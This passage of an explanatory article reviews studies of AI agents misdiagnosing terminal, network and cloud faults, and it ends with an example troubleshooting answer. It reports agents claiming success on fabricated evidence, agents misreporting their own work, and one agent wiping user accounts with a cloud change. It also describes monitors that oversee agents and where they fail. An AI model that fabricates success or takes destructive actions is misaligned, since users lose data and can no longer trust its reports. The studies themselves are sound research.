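One of the two runs that Zhao and colleagues describe in detail is almost a mirror image of the deploy.sh example. The task was to create a shared folder, /srv/shared, with particular access rules. Gemini 2.5 Pro, running in MiniSWE, assumed that this required administrator's rights, so it put `sudo` in front of its command. On Linux, `sudo` is a program that runs another command with such rights. The reply was:

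`/bin/sh: 1: sudo: not found`

This means that the program sudo is not installed. Containers often lack it, because the user inside them is often the administrator, called root, already. The agent instead concluded that it did not have "sudo privileges" and tried this:

`mkdir -p /srv/shared && sudo groupadd research`

The same message came back. The agent concluded that it lacked permission to create /srv/shared, tried a folder under /tmp, concluded that it could not create that either, and ended up in its home directory.

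The commands show that this diagnosis was wrong. With `&&`, the shell runs the second command only if the first succeeds. The error about `sudo` could not have appeared until `mkdir` had succeeded, so /srv/shared already existed when the agent wrote that it could not create it. The home directory was /root, which belongs to the administrator account, root, as did the folder the agent made there. The agent therefore almost certainly had full rights from the start, and the remedy was to delete `sudo`.

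Here the agent blamed permissions when the command had named a missing program. This reverses the mistake in the deploy.sh example, where the system refused permission and the assistant blamed the text of the script. A familiar association could explain both mistakes. People write about `sudo` mostly when discussing permissions, much as they write about `chmod +x` when they see "Permission denied".

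A single command, `id -u`, would have distinguished between the possible causes, since it prints 0 for root and another number for anyone else. The exit status would also have helped, because it would have been 127 (not found) rather than 126 (not executable).

After building the folder in its home directory and setting the owner, group and access rules, the agent did check its work. It listed the rules with `getfacl` and found them in place. The result was accurate, but it was for `~/srv/shared`, and the task required `/srv/shared`.

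### A directory change that went nowhere

In the other run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a Git repository, a folder whose history the program Git records. Working in Terminus 2, it searched for the repository and tried to move into it:

`REPO_DIR=$(dirname "$(find . -name .git | head -1)"); cd "$REPO_DIR"`

The command printed nothing, and GPT-5 took this to mean that it was inside the repository. It was still in /app, the folder where it had started.

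Zhao and colleagues describe this as a `cd` command that failed silently, but `cd` normally prints a message when it fails. More likely, the search found nothing, `dirname` turned the empty result into `.` (the current folder), and `cd .` succeeded without changing folders. In that case even the exit status would have indicated success. The command was about equally likely to print nothing whether or not the agent had moved, so the lack of output was no evidence that it had.

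This was step 2. At step 6, GPT-5 ran two Git commands to set up a branch, a separate line of changes, and again saw no output. That is harder to explain, because Git normally prints an error immediately when run outside a repository. The agent then wrote every page of the site in /app and saw no error messages until step 23, when it tried to record its work and got the error "not a git repository".

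Running `git status` after the directory change would have exposed the mistake 20 steps earlier. Even at step 23, the agent might still have recovered by looking for the repository again and copying the pages into it.

### Repairing the wrong problem

Zhao and colleagues also labelled what each agent mostly did after lock-in. They count the steps after that point as wasted.

| What the agent mostly did | Share of failed runs | Share of wasted steps | Median steps remaining |
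|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Repeated the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Ran checks that could not change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Claimed success on fabricated evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |
| Stopped | 18% | 4% | 2 |

The first row shows the clearest case of misdiagnosis. These agents noticed that something was wrong, but they misidentified the cause and kept trying to fix it. An adviser with the same wrong idea would have suggested one or two fixes and then waited for the user, who might have given up or asked someone else. The figures include only the number of steps, not the effects of the unnecessary repairs on the machine.

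Fabricated success was more common than the table shows, because it also occurred in runs where the agent mostly did something else. Of all failed runs, 26% included a claim of success backed by fake evidence. In 84% of those cases, the fabrication began at or after lock-in, so it usually covered up a failure that had already happened. Fabricated success is the worst of the five outcomes for a user who reads only the final report, because nothing prompts them to look further.

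Zhao and colleagues tested whether an observer could notice the problem in time by having a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read the beginning of a run and judge whether it had already passed lock-in. Its alarms were correct 82% of the time, but it caught only 18.2% of the locked-in runs when given the name of the task, and 28.8% when also given the requirements. For false premises, the figure rose from 15% to 32%. It hardly ever raised the alarm before lock-in. A run that rests on an unchecked assumption can look orderly from outside, as GPT-5's did for most of its length.

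### Newer models, harder tasks

All seven models date from 2025, and the combinations in the study succeeded on between 19% and 45% of tasks. Agents have improved a lot since then. In May 2026, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex program scored 83.4% on version 2.1 of the benchmark, according to Terminal-Bench's leaderboard. Terminus 2, which scored between 29% and 43% in the study by Zhao and colleagues, reached 80.4% with Claude Fable 5. This comparison is rough because the two sets of tasks differ, but the choice of tasks is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

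The benchmark's developers responded with harder tasks. According to Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest on version 3.0, at 34.4%, and Claude Fable 5 scored 33.8%, down from 83.8% on version 2.1. For version 4.0, the developers removed tasks that had become too easy, repaired others and adjusted the time and computing power that agents get. Vellum, an AI company, lists 37.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol on that version and 57.7% for GPT-6 Astra, the newest of these models, which therefore still failed about two in five tasks.

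These scores measure how often agents fail but not why. The table of triggers describes agents from 2025, and newer models may have improved in either their knowledge or how carefully they check their premises without improving in the other.

### Finding one cause of two

*CTBench* (Yan, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models specifically on troubleshooting, while Terminal-Bench covers all kinds of work. Fifteen telecom engineers, each with about 20 years' experience, turned real maintenance cases into 126 diagnostic tasks, such as explaining why one office computer cannot reach a particular address. The agent sends commands to routers, switches and firewalls from several manufacturers, and the benchmark returns output that engineers had recorded from real devices.

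An answer counted as correct only if it gave the device, the affected part and the type of fault for every root cause, and nothing else.

| Who diagnosed the faults | Correct, out of 126 |
|---|---|
| Human experts | 102 (81%) |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 60 (48%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 in Claude Code | 44 (35%) |
| Qwen3.7-Max in HermesAgent | 32 (25%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro in HermesAgent | 22 (17%) |

The experts, who had not helped review the tasks, needed 40 to 60 minutes for each one and still missed almost a fifth of them.

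Three specialists then read the failed runs of two of the agents. Of GPT-5.5's 66 failures, 28 omitted at least one root cause, 23 named the wrong kind of fault and 13 placed the fault on the wrong device or part. In one omission, a user's traffic was blocked both by a firewall that had no rule permitting that user and by a gateway whose address list lacked the user's address. GPT-5.5 reported only the firewall. Yan and colleagues describe it as stopping at the "first locally plausible cause".

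That fairly describes one run, but the specialists counted omitted causes, and an agent can omit a cause for other reasons. It may have seen the evidence for the second fault and mistaken it for a consequence of the first. The instructions may also have encouraged early stopping. They asked for a complete set of causes but also told the agent to avoid "broad exhaustive sweeps" and repeated commands once it had enough evidence. An agent that stopped after finding one root cause would have missed at least one other in nearly half of the tasks (60 of 126).

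Yan and colleagues report that in many cases agents ran relevant commands and saw useful output but drew the wrong conclusion. Getting the commands to work was rarely the main difficulty. In one run, GPT-5.5 found the right firewall but blamed its routing settings, when the actual fault was a disabled protocol for switching to a backup device.

Correct diagnoses also often came without all the expected checks. In 47 of its 60 correct diagnoses, GPT-5.5 skipped at least one command on the experts' list. This resembles the unsupported diagnoses in Cloud-OpsBench, but the measure is stricter because CTBench accepts only one route to the evidence. Yan and colleagues deliberately removed equivalent commands from the recordings. An agent that tries a valid command with no recording gets the reply "permission denied", whatever the network's actual permissions, though the instructions warn agents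 not to treat missing output as proof of a fault.

### What developers noticed

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 real sessions in which developers worked with agents such as Cursor and Claude Code, in a code editor or at the command line. Unlike benchmarks, these sessions had a user who could interrupt the agent. The developers had published the logs or agreed to their publication. GPT-5.4 searched the logs for episodes in which a developer visibly corrected the agent or complained, and found 16,118. Two people checked a sample of 200 episodes and judged 93% to be genuine.

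The agent misdiagnosed the technical situation in 11.56% of the episodes, or roughly 1,860. The most common cause, at 41%, was acting before gathering enough information. Misdiagnosis was less common than breaking an explicit instruction (38.33%), misunderstanding what the developer wanted (26.95%) or misreporting the agent's own work (22.58%). An episode could belong to several categories.

One developer pasted the output of a failed build, which included problems that a linter, a program that checks code for likely mistakes, had found in particular files. The agent replied that those files did not exist in the project and blamed outdated settings at the company hosting the website. The developer ran the build again and got the same messages. The fault was in the code listed in those messages, but the agent had steered the developer towards clearing caches and adding placeholder files.

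Developers often discovered false reports of success by using the product. One asked an agent to check a finished feature item by item. The agent said all ten items were complete, but the developer's next message contained a database error, because the feature needed a column that did not exist. Such a report is not necessarily a fabrication in Zhao and colleagues' sense, since false reports of success also include cases where an agent claimed success too soon.

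Tang and colleagues could tell from the logs how an episode was resolved in only 1,504 cases (9.33%). In 91.49% of those, the agent corrected the problem after the developer objected. The developer took over in 5.52%, and the agent corrected itself in 2.99%.

The method excludes most cases in which agents notice their own mistakes, so it can't show that they almost never do. It counts an error only if a developer objected to it, which leaves out errors that the agent fixed before anyone complained and errors that developers quietly repaired or never discovered. In Zhao and colleagues' study, where nobody was there to object, 71% of successful runs included at least one error from which the agent recovered.

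Most episodes wasted the developer's time and reduced their trust but did no damage to the system. Damage was hard to reverse in only 11 cases. In one, a developer wanted to let users log in without passwords, and the agent made a change to the cloud configuration that destroyed the existing user accounts. It then prepared another change that would have deleted them again. An assistant that only gave advice could have recommended the same change, but the developer could have read it before applying it.

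Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per developer message fell, as did the share of episodes that were wrong diagnoses. The share of inaccurate reports grew, but the increase was not statistically significant within editor sessions or command-line sessions alone. The mix of agents and tasks also changed over that period, so better models may be only part of the explanation.

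### Does access to the machine solve the problem?

The ability to run commands clearly helps when the assistant is missing a fact. In 19 of the CTBench tasks, the command that would have revealed the fault directly was unavailable, so agents had to infer the cause from indirect evidence. When Yan and colleagues made the direct evidence available, GPT-5.5 went from 7 correct diagnoses to 14, DeepSeek-V4-Pro from 3 to 9 and Qwen3.7-Max from 7 to 10. Claude Sonnet 5.5 stayed at 14. The sample is small and each agent tried each task once, but the direction of the effect agrees with Marozzo and Liò's experiment on asking users questions.

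Zhao and colleagues' data show the limits of giving an assistant access to the system. Successful and failed runs received visible error signals about equally often (74% and 72%), but the assistant responded to at least one signal in 92% of successful runs, compared with 37% of failed runs before lock-in.

The 92% must refer to runs that received a signal, since only 74% of successful runs received one. If the 37% also refers to runs that received a signal, we can work out roughly how each group of runs ended.

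| Error signal and response | Runs | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Signal, and the agent responded | about 730 | 57% |
| Signal, but no response in time | about 570 | 6% |
| No signal | about 490 | 32% |

Overall, runs with a signal succeeded 35% of the time, hardly more than runs without one. On these figures, an error message helped very little unless the agent acted on it.

However, the contrast between 57% and 6% exaggerates the benefit of responding. The count covers every step of a successful run but stops at lock-in for a failed one, so agents in failed runs had less time to respond. The first visible sign of trouble also tended to come after lock-in, so some agents in the middle row may have had nothing to respond to until it was too late. GPT-5 received no useful message about its directory until step 23. Because lock-in means that the agent did not recover, failing to respond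 is also partly built into the definition of a failed run.

An agent can also notice an error and respond to it wrongly. The agents that spent a median of 21 further steps trying to fix the wrong problem had noticed that something was wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded to "sudo: not found" by moving first to /tmp and then to its home directory, neither of which had anything to do with the missing program.

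## What makes the diagnosis more reliable?

In the "sudo: not found" run, `id -u` would have shown Gemini 2.5 Pro within a second that it already had administrator's rights. Most remedies for misdiagnosis involve obtaining a fact like that before anyone changes the machine. The fact can come from the user, a test, a manual or a debugger, and getting it from any of these takes some time or effort.

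### When should an assistant ask first?

Suppose an assistant's diagnosis is right with probability $p$, a wrong fix wastes $L$ minutes, and a question takes $c$ minutes and always reveals the cause. If the assistant recommends its fix immediately, the expected waste is $(1-p)L$. If it asks first, the waste is $c$. The right fix takes equally long either way, so we can leave it out. Asking is better when

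$$(1-p)L > c, \quad\text{or}\quad p < 1 - \frac{c}{L}$$

If a wrong fix wastes 20 minutes and asking a question takes one minute, the assistant should recommend a fix without asking only if it is more than 95% sure ($1 - 1/20 = 0.95$).

The result depends heavily on $L$. A user loses roughly twenty minutes by rewriting line 12 and then searching the rest of the script for similar mistakes. For a needless `chmod +x`, $L$ is only a few seconds, so asking first gains almost nothing. If a wrong fix could destroy the user's files, nearly any relevant question is worth asking.

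Real answers don't always reveal the cause. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, tested a version of the rule that allows for this. They simulated a robot arm that failed to pick up or place objects, and they knew the cause of each failure because they had introduced it themselves. For example, an object might slip because the grip was too weak, the object too heavy or its surface too slippery. A model could choose a repair or ask a simulated person one question first. The scripted reply named the true cause 80% of the time, was useless 15% of the time and named a wrong cause 5% of the time.

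If $u$ is the chance of a useless reply and $w$ the chance of a wrong one, asking pays when

$$(1-u)(1-p)L > c + wL$$

The left side is the waste that an informative reply prevents, and the right side is the penalty for asking the question plus the waste from wrong replies. Pathak and Krishna set the penalty at 10 for a wrong repair and 3 for a question, which gives a threshold of 0.59, compared with 0.70 if replies were perfect. In the 20-minute example, equally unreliable replies would lower the threshold from 0.95 to 0.88.

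### Did the models know when to ask?

Pathak and Krishna let six open models with 7 to 16 billion parameters choose whether to ask the stand-in. From camera images alone, none diagnosed the failures better than always guessing the most common cause would have. Asking helped a great deal, and the four models with reported results chose the right cause 70% to 81% of the time when they asked, about as often as the stand-in named it.

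The models were poor at deciding when to ask. In the first round of tests, Qwen2.5-VL gave a confidence of 50 out of 100 for every failed grasp. Cosmos-Reason2 gave 100, even when it answered that the cause could not be determined. When Pathak and Krishna removed that option, the stated confidence varied a little but was still unrelated to whether the diagnosis was right. How often the models declined to give a diagnosis also depended on the order of the options in the prompt. In three of six combinations of model and failure type, moving "cannot be determined" from the end of the list to the beginning cut refusals from 78–100% to at most 6%.

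The models also did not respond sensibly to the penalty for asking a question. When the penalties were stated, three of them asked every time, even when the penalty for a question was as large as for a wrong repair. Llama-3.2 asked in only 19% to 29% of cases, even when the penalty for asking was small.

Using the internal probability that Pixtral assigned to its chosen answer to decide which cases to ask about could have achieved 56% of the possible gain, while using its stated confidence achieved none. Pathak and Krishna therefore recommend measuring a model's accuracy on each type of failure in advance and using that accuracy as $p$. A developer could do this for common error messages, but someone with a single broken script can't.

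These models were small, and each was tested on only 35 or 36 failures per type. The largest assistants may be better at judging themselves. But the much stronger models that Kalai and colleagues tested on factual questions also answered more often than the stated penalties justified.

The wording of the reply also mattered. When Pathak and Krishna replaced direct replies, such as "that one is heavier than it looks", with descriptions of the arm straining, accuracy after asking fell from 79% to 54% for Qwen2.5-VL and from 77% to 48% for Cosmos3-Nano. It changed little for two other models. A troubleshooting assistant can avoid some of this loss by asking for a command's output instead of a description.

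It should also avoid asking only about the cause it already suspects. The two models whose questions Pathak and Krishna analysed never asked an open question about what had gone wrong, and mostly asked the person to confirm a suspected cause. For deploy.sh, such a question would be "Is there a quoting mistake on line 12?" The user might truthfully answer yes and be no closer to starting the script.

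### Letting a test choose between rival causes

An assistant that can run tests can list several possible causes and look for a result that shows which one is right. *AI-Driven Trouble Ticket Generation and Misconfiguration Diagnosis in Enterprise Systems*, an undated paper, describes a system that does this for company networks. The system uses a small language model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, to generate up to five questions for the user and turn the replies into a list of symptoms. It compares the symptoms with descriptions of settings that might be wrong, then suggests tests. An older program called ConfExp runs the tests and keeps the scores.

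Each setting has a score between −1 and 1, and a lower score means the setting is more suspect. A failed test lowers the scores of all the settings it depends on but divides its weight among them, so a test that depends on only one setting counts more against that setting than a test that depends on three.

In the paper's main example, a user's VPN, an encrypted connection to the company network, kept dropping on Wi-Fi but not on a mobile connection. The system scored each possible cause, with lower scores meaning more suspicion, and started with the maximum packet size at −0.19, the network interface at −0.15 and the IP address at −0.10. A general check of the interface failed, which lowered all three scores by 0.20. A test with large packets, which depended only on the packet size, then lowered that setting's score to −0.6, the threshold for naming it as the cause, and the diagnosis was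 correct.

The system needed only two tests because the complaint was accurate. When the user instead complained of a slow VPN and a slow website, the system identified the wrong settings as likely causes and took 12 tests to find the same fault.

The paper reports that the system identified the faulty setting in over 93% of 75 simulated faults and needed up to 47% fewer tests than ConfExp without the conversation. On five of the faults, the system needed 18 tests in total and ConfExp needed 30, so the system used 40% fewer. Five experienced administrators needed 36.4 on average, but they saw only the initial complaint and could not ask the user anything.

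The accuracy figure warrants some caution because it counts a tie between the right setting and a wrong one as a success. The detailed results also include rates of 92.86%, 7.14% and 21.43%, which are multiples of one fourteenth. None of them is a possible share of 75 faults, so they may come from a smaller set.

The rules for stopping are questionable too. In the VPN example, the system was supposed to stop only if every other setting scored at least zero, but the interface scored −0.35 and the address −0.30. Another rule ends the diagnosis if at least half of the tests have passed, on the grounds that the machine is probably healthy. But most tests would pass on the computer that holds deploy.sh, since its only fault is one mount option.

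### Why running every test is not the answer

*TSGuard* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) studies real incidents from Microsoft's Azure cloud in which customers' AI jobs failed. The system, also called TSGuard, first looks for similar past incidents and runs checks for the causes found there. If those checks confirm nothing, it searches a tree of 97 detailed causes, starting with the most likely branches and leaving a branch when a check rules it out. Engineers chose the checks for each cause in advance.

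Yang and colleagues built the tree and the database from older incidents and tested the system on 208 later ones. The table gives the *micro F1* score, which combines the share of reported causes that were right with the share of true causes that the method found. A perfect score is 1.

| Method | Micro F1 | Time spent on checks |
|---|---|---|
| TSGuard | 0.854 | 304 seconds |
| Search of the tree alone | 0.780 | 569 seconds |
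| RCACopilot: compare with past incidents, no checks | 0.656 | None |
| Run every check, then decide | 0.617 | 830 seconds |
| OpenAI's o1-preview: read the description and decide | 0.613 | None |

The paper's headline improvement of 19.8 percentage points, reported as 19.8%, is the difference between TSGuard and RCACopilot. RCACopilot was at a disadvantage because Yang and colleagues left out its information-collection stage, which was specific to email services. TSGuard's improvement over searching the tree alone was 7.4 points. The 63.4% reduction in time is relative to a different baseline, the method that runs every check.

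Running every check took the longest and was hardly more accurate than reading the description. According to Yang and colleagues, trivial fluctuations in some test results misled the model, and it overlooked the decisive results. This resembles Claude's diagnosis of the Clock app from log entries that also appear on healthy Macs. The method also lacked the tree and the past incidents, which may have affected its accuracy, but the finding suggests that more evidence doesn't help much if the model can't tell which results matter.

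TSGuard costs about 10 cents per incident in model fees, plus the engineers' work on the checks. Its main weakness is diagnosing incidents whose cause nobody has put in the tree. To simulate this, Yang and colleagues removed one complicated cause, a mismatch between two software versions, and accuracy on those incidents fell from 42.5% to zero. For two simpler causes, accuracy after removal was 75% and 94%.

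The system also did much worse when users had caused the problem themselves. The error messages in these cases came from Azure's infrastructure, so TSGuard tended to diagnose a fault there. Yang and colleagues plan to let it diagnose the infrastructure as healthy, which would at least direct users back to their own settings.

### Supplying what the model cannot see

Sometimes the model lacks local knowledge. In another case described by Yang and colleagues, a job reported that it could not open a network device called mlx5_1. GPT-4o attributed the error to faulty hardware and suggested checking with the command `ibv_devinfo`. On those machines, the command is unavailable inside containers even when everything works, so its failure would have seemed to confirm a false diagnosis. The engineers knew that mlx5_1 was an ordinary Ethernet device and that the user had mistakenly included it in a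 setting for another kind of network. One line of internal documentation could have given the model this information.

In *ChatDBG*, Levin, van Kempen and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of context by adding it in stages. The ChatDBG tool connects a language model to a debugger, a program that pauses other software so that someone can inspect it. They tested it on 22 faulty Python programs written by students, running each program ten times in every configuration. They counted an answer as successful if it explained the error accurately and gave a usable fix.

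The simplest configuration was roughly what a user gets by pasting an error report into a chat. The next one added more of the surrounding code and the values of the program's variables, which helped with some crashes but not much with programs that ran and produced wrong results. When the model could also run debugger commands, success reached 57%, nearly twice the rate without them, even though the user asked only "why?" Asking about the specific failure, such as "Why am I not able to sample 100 rows?", raised success to 67%, and one follow-up request to continue and provide a fix raised it to 85%.

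These results are for a late-2023 GPT-4 model, so current models would probably do better in every configuration. The order of the gains is more informative than their size. The model did better when it could look things up and when the user said what should have happened.

Debugger access did not reliably lead to the root cause. In a second test on eight C and C++ programs, 36% of the suggested fixes addressed the root cause, and another 55% addressed only the immediate cause of the crash. Several programs crashed because they copied overly long input into a fixed amount of memory. The suggested fix was typically to cut the input short, which stops the crash but discards data without warning.

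Context can also introduce a false premise. ChatDBG's instructions tell the model that the root cause is probably in the user's source code. That assumption is sensible for students' programs, but for deploy.sh it would point the model to line 12. Levin and colleagues also found that adding features sometimes lowered the success rate, which they attribute to longer and more complex prompts.

The most useful details a chat user can add therefore include the exact command, the complete error message, the system and program versions, and what the user has already tried. If a log is long, the same log from a working machine may help more than another thousand lines from the broken one.

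### Does a second look help?

Asking a model to review its answer takes almost no effort but gives it no new facts. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested this kind of review on 29 open models. After review, accuracy fell in 20 of 28 cases on yes-or-no questions about a text, in 10 of 28 on school arithmetic, and in 9 of 26 on puzzles about correlation and causation.

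A review can repair wrong answers and spoil right ones. Let $a$ be the share of answers that are right at first, $r$ the share of wrong answers that the review repairs, and $h$ the share of right answers that it spoils. The change in accuracy is

$$(1-a)\,r - a\,h$$

This is positive only if

$$a < \frac{r}{r+h}$$

A routine review is likely to add less when the first diagnosis is more accurate. On the yes-or-no questions, Llama-3.1-70B corrected 35.0% of its wrong answers and changed 5.4% of its right answers to wrong ones. At those rates, a review raises accuracy only for a model that starts below about 87%. Llama-3.1-70B started at 89%, so its accuracy fell by 1.1 points. A much smaller Llama model rose from 17% to 43% on the arithmetic problems after a review, even though it changed nearly a fifth of its right answers to wrong ones.

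The wording of the request also affects accuracy. Zhang compared five instructions on 11 models, and all five lowered accuracy on average. A neutral request lowered it least, and stronger encouragement to change the answer lowered it more. A user who tells the assistant that it is probably wrong may therefore lead it to abandon a correct diagnosis.

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) got better results with mostly stronger models in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*. Reviewing their own answers helped the models most on puzzles that required assigning "true" or "false" to variables so that a list of conditions held. Solutions to such puzzles are hard to find but easy to check. On these puzzles, reviews removed about two thirds of the errors on average, and no model changed more than 2.1% of all its answers from right to wrong. On sets of harder reasoning and knowledge questions,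 models changed up to 13.25% of their answers from right to wrong.

Diagnosis partly resembles both kinds of task. A model can check whether a suspected cause is consistent with everything the user reported, which could rule out the quoting mistake, because the error message has no line number. But rereading the user's report would not reveal how the disk is mounted. Asking "Which of my observations would this cause fail to explain?" is probably better than asking "Are you sure?", though neither study tested it on troubleshooting.

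Starting a new conversation may also help. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) cites work by Tsui in which models failed to correct errors in their own output but corrected the same errors when someone else appeared to have made them. The paper proposes reviewing work in a separate session for this reason, though it did not measure that effect directly. The new session still needs the original error message, because without it the reviewer can judge only whether the diagnosis sounds plausible.

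### Interrupting an agent

An agent can spend many steps on the wrong problem before it finishes. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta that tries to intervene earlier. Every few steps, a second model reads the coding agent's record and, if it finds a problem, inserts advice into the conversation, such as telling the agent to stop rereading a file that hasn't changed. The user doesn't see this advice, and the agent keeps working during the check.

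Nanda and colleagues examined 10,554 runs with at least one such intervention. The agent recovered in 90.9% of the runs with one intervention and in 79.1% of those with several. A judge model classified the agent as having recovered if it made progress over the next 15 steps without repeating the problem, whether or not it completed the task correctly.

In a manual check of dozens of runs, 85.7% of those the judge had marked as recovered had actually recovered. If that rate holds throughout, the true recovery rate for a single intervention is between 78% and 87%. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that some of these agents would have recovered without help.

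Comparisons with a control group show smaller benefits. In a 15-day trial, engineers had to step in 4.2% less often per session when the system was on, and agents used 5.3% fewer tokens, the text fragments that models read and write. The share of failed tool calls fell from 5.29% to 5.07%. In a separate test, the observer flagged problems in 15.1% of its checks when it could intervene and in 18.6% when it could only watch. The gains are modest but come from real work, and the system appears to save more computation than it uses.

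Advice doesn't always work. Among the unsuccessful cases that Nanda and colleagues read, the agent had ignored the advice in 37%.

A more basic limitation is that the observer looks for departures from the user's instructions, endless loops and failed tool calls. An agent that misdiagnoses a problem and neatly rewrites line 12 may show none of these. The monitor that Zhao and colleagues tested also missed most false premises. An observer would probably do better if it had to name the agent's current diagnosis and the test that supports it, but Nanda and colleagues did not try this.

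### A better answer for deploy.sh

For deploy.sh, `chmod +x` would be a reasonable first try, but `findmnt` is just as quick, changes nothing, and can reveal a problem that would also stop the nightly job. The `-T` option shows only the disk that holds a given file. A good answer might read as follows.

> The system refused to start the file, so the problem isn't in the commands from line 2 onwards. Most likely the file lacks execute permission or its disk is mounted with `noexec`, but I can't tell which from the message. Running `findmnt -T deploy.sh` will show the mount options. If they include `noexec`, you can move the script to a disk that allows execution and start it from there. `bash deploy.sh` should work in the meantime, but any job that starts the file directly will keep failing. If they don't include `noexec`, you can run `chmod +x deploy.sh` and try again. If you still get "Permission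 denied" after either fix, my diagnosis is wrong or incomplete. In that case, please could you send me the script's first line and the output of `ls -l deploy.sh` before you change anything else?
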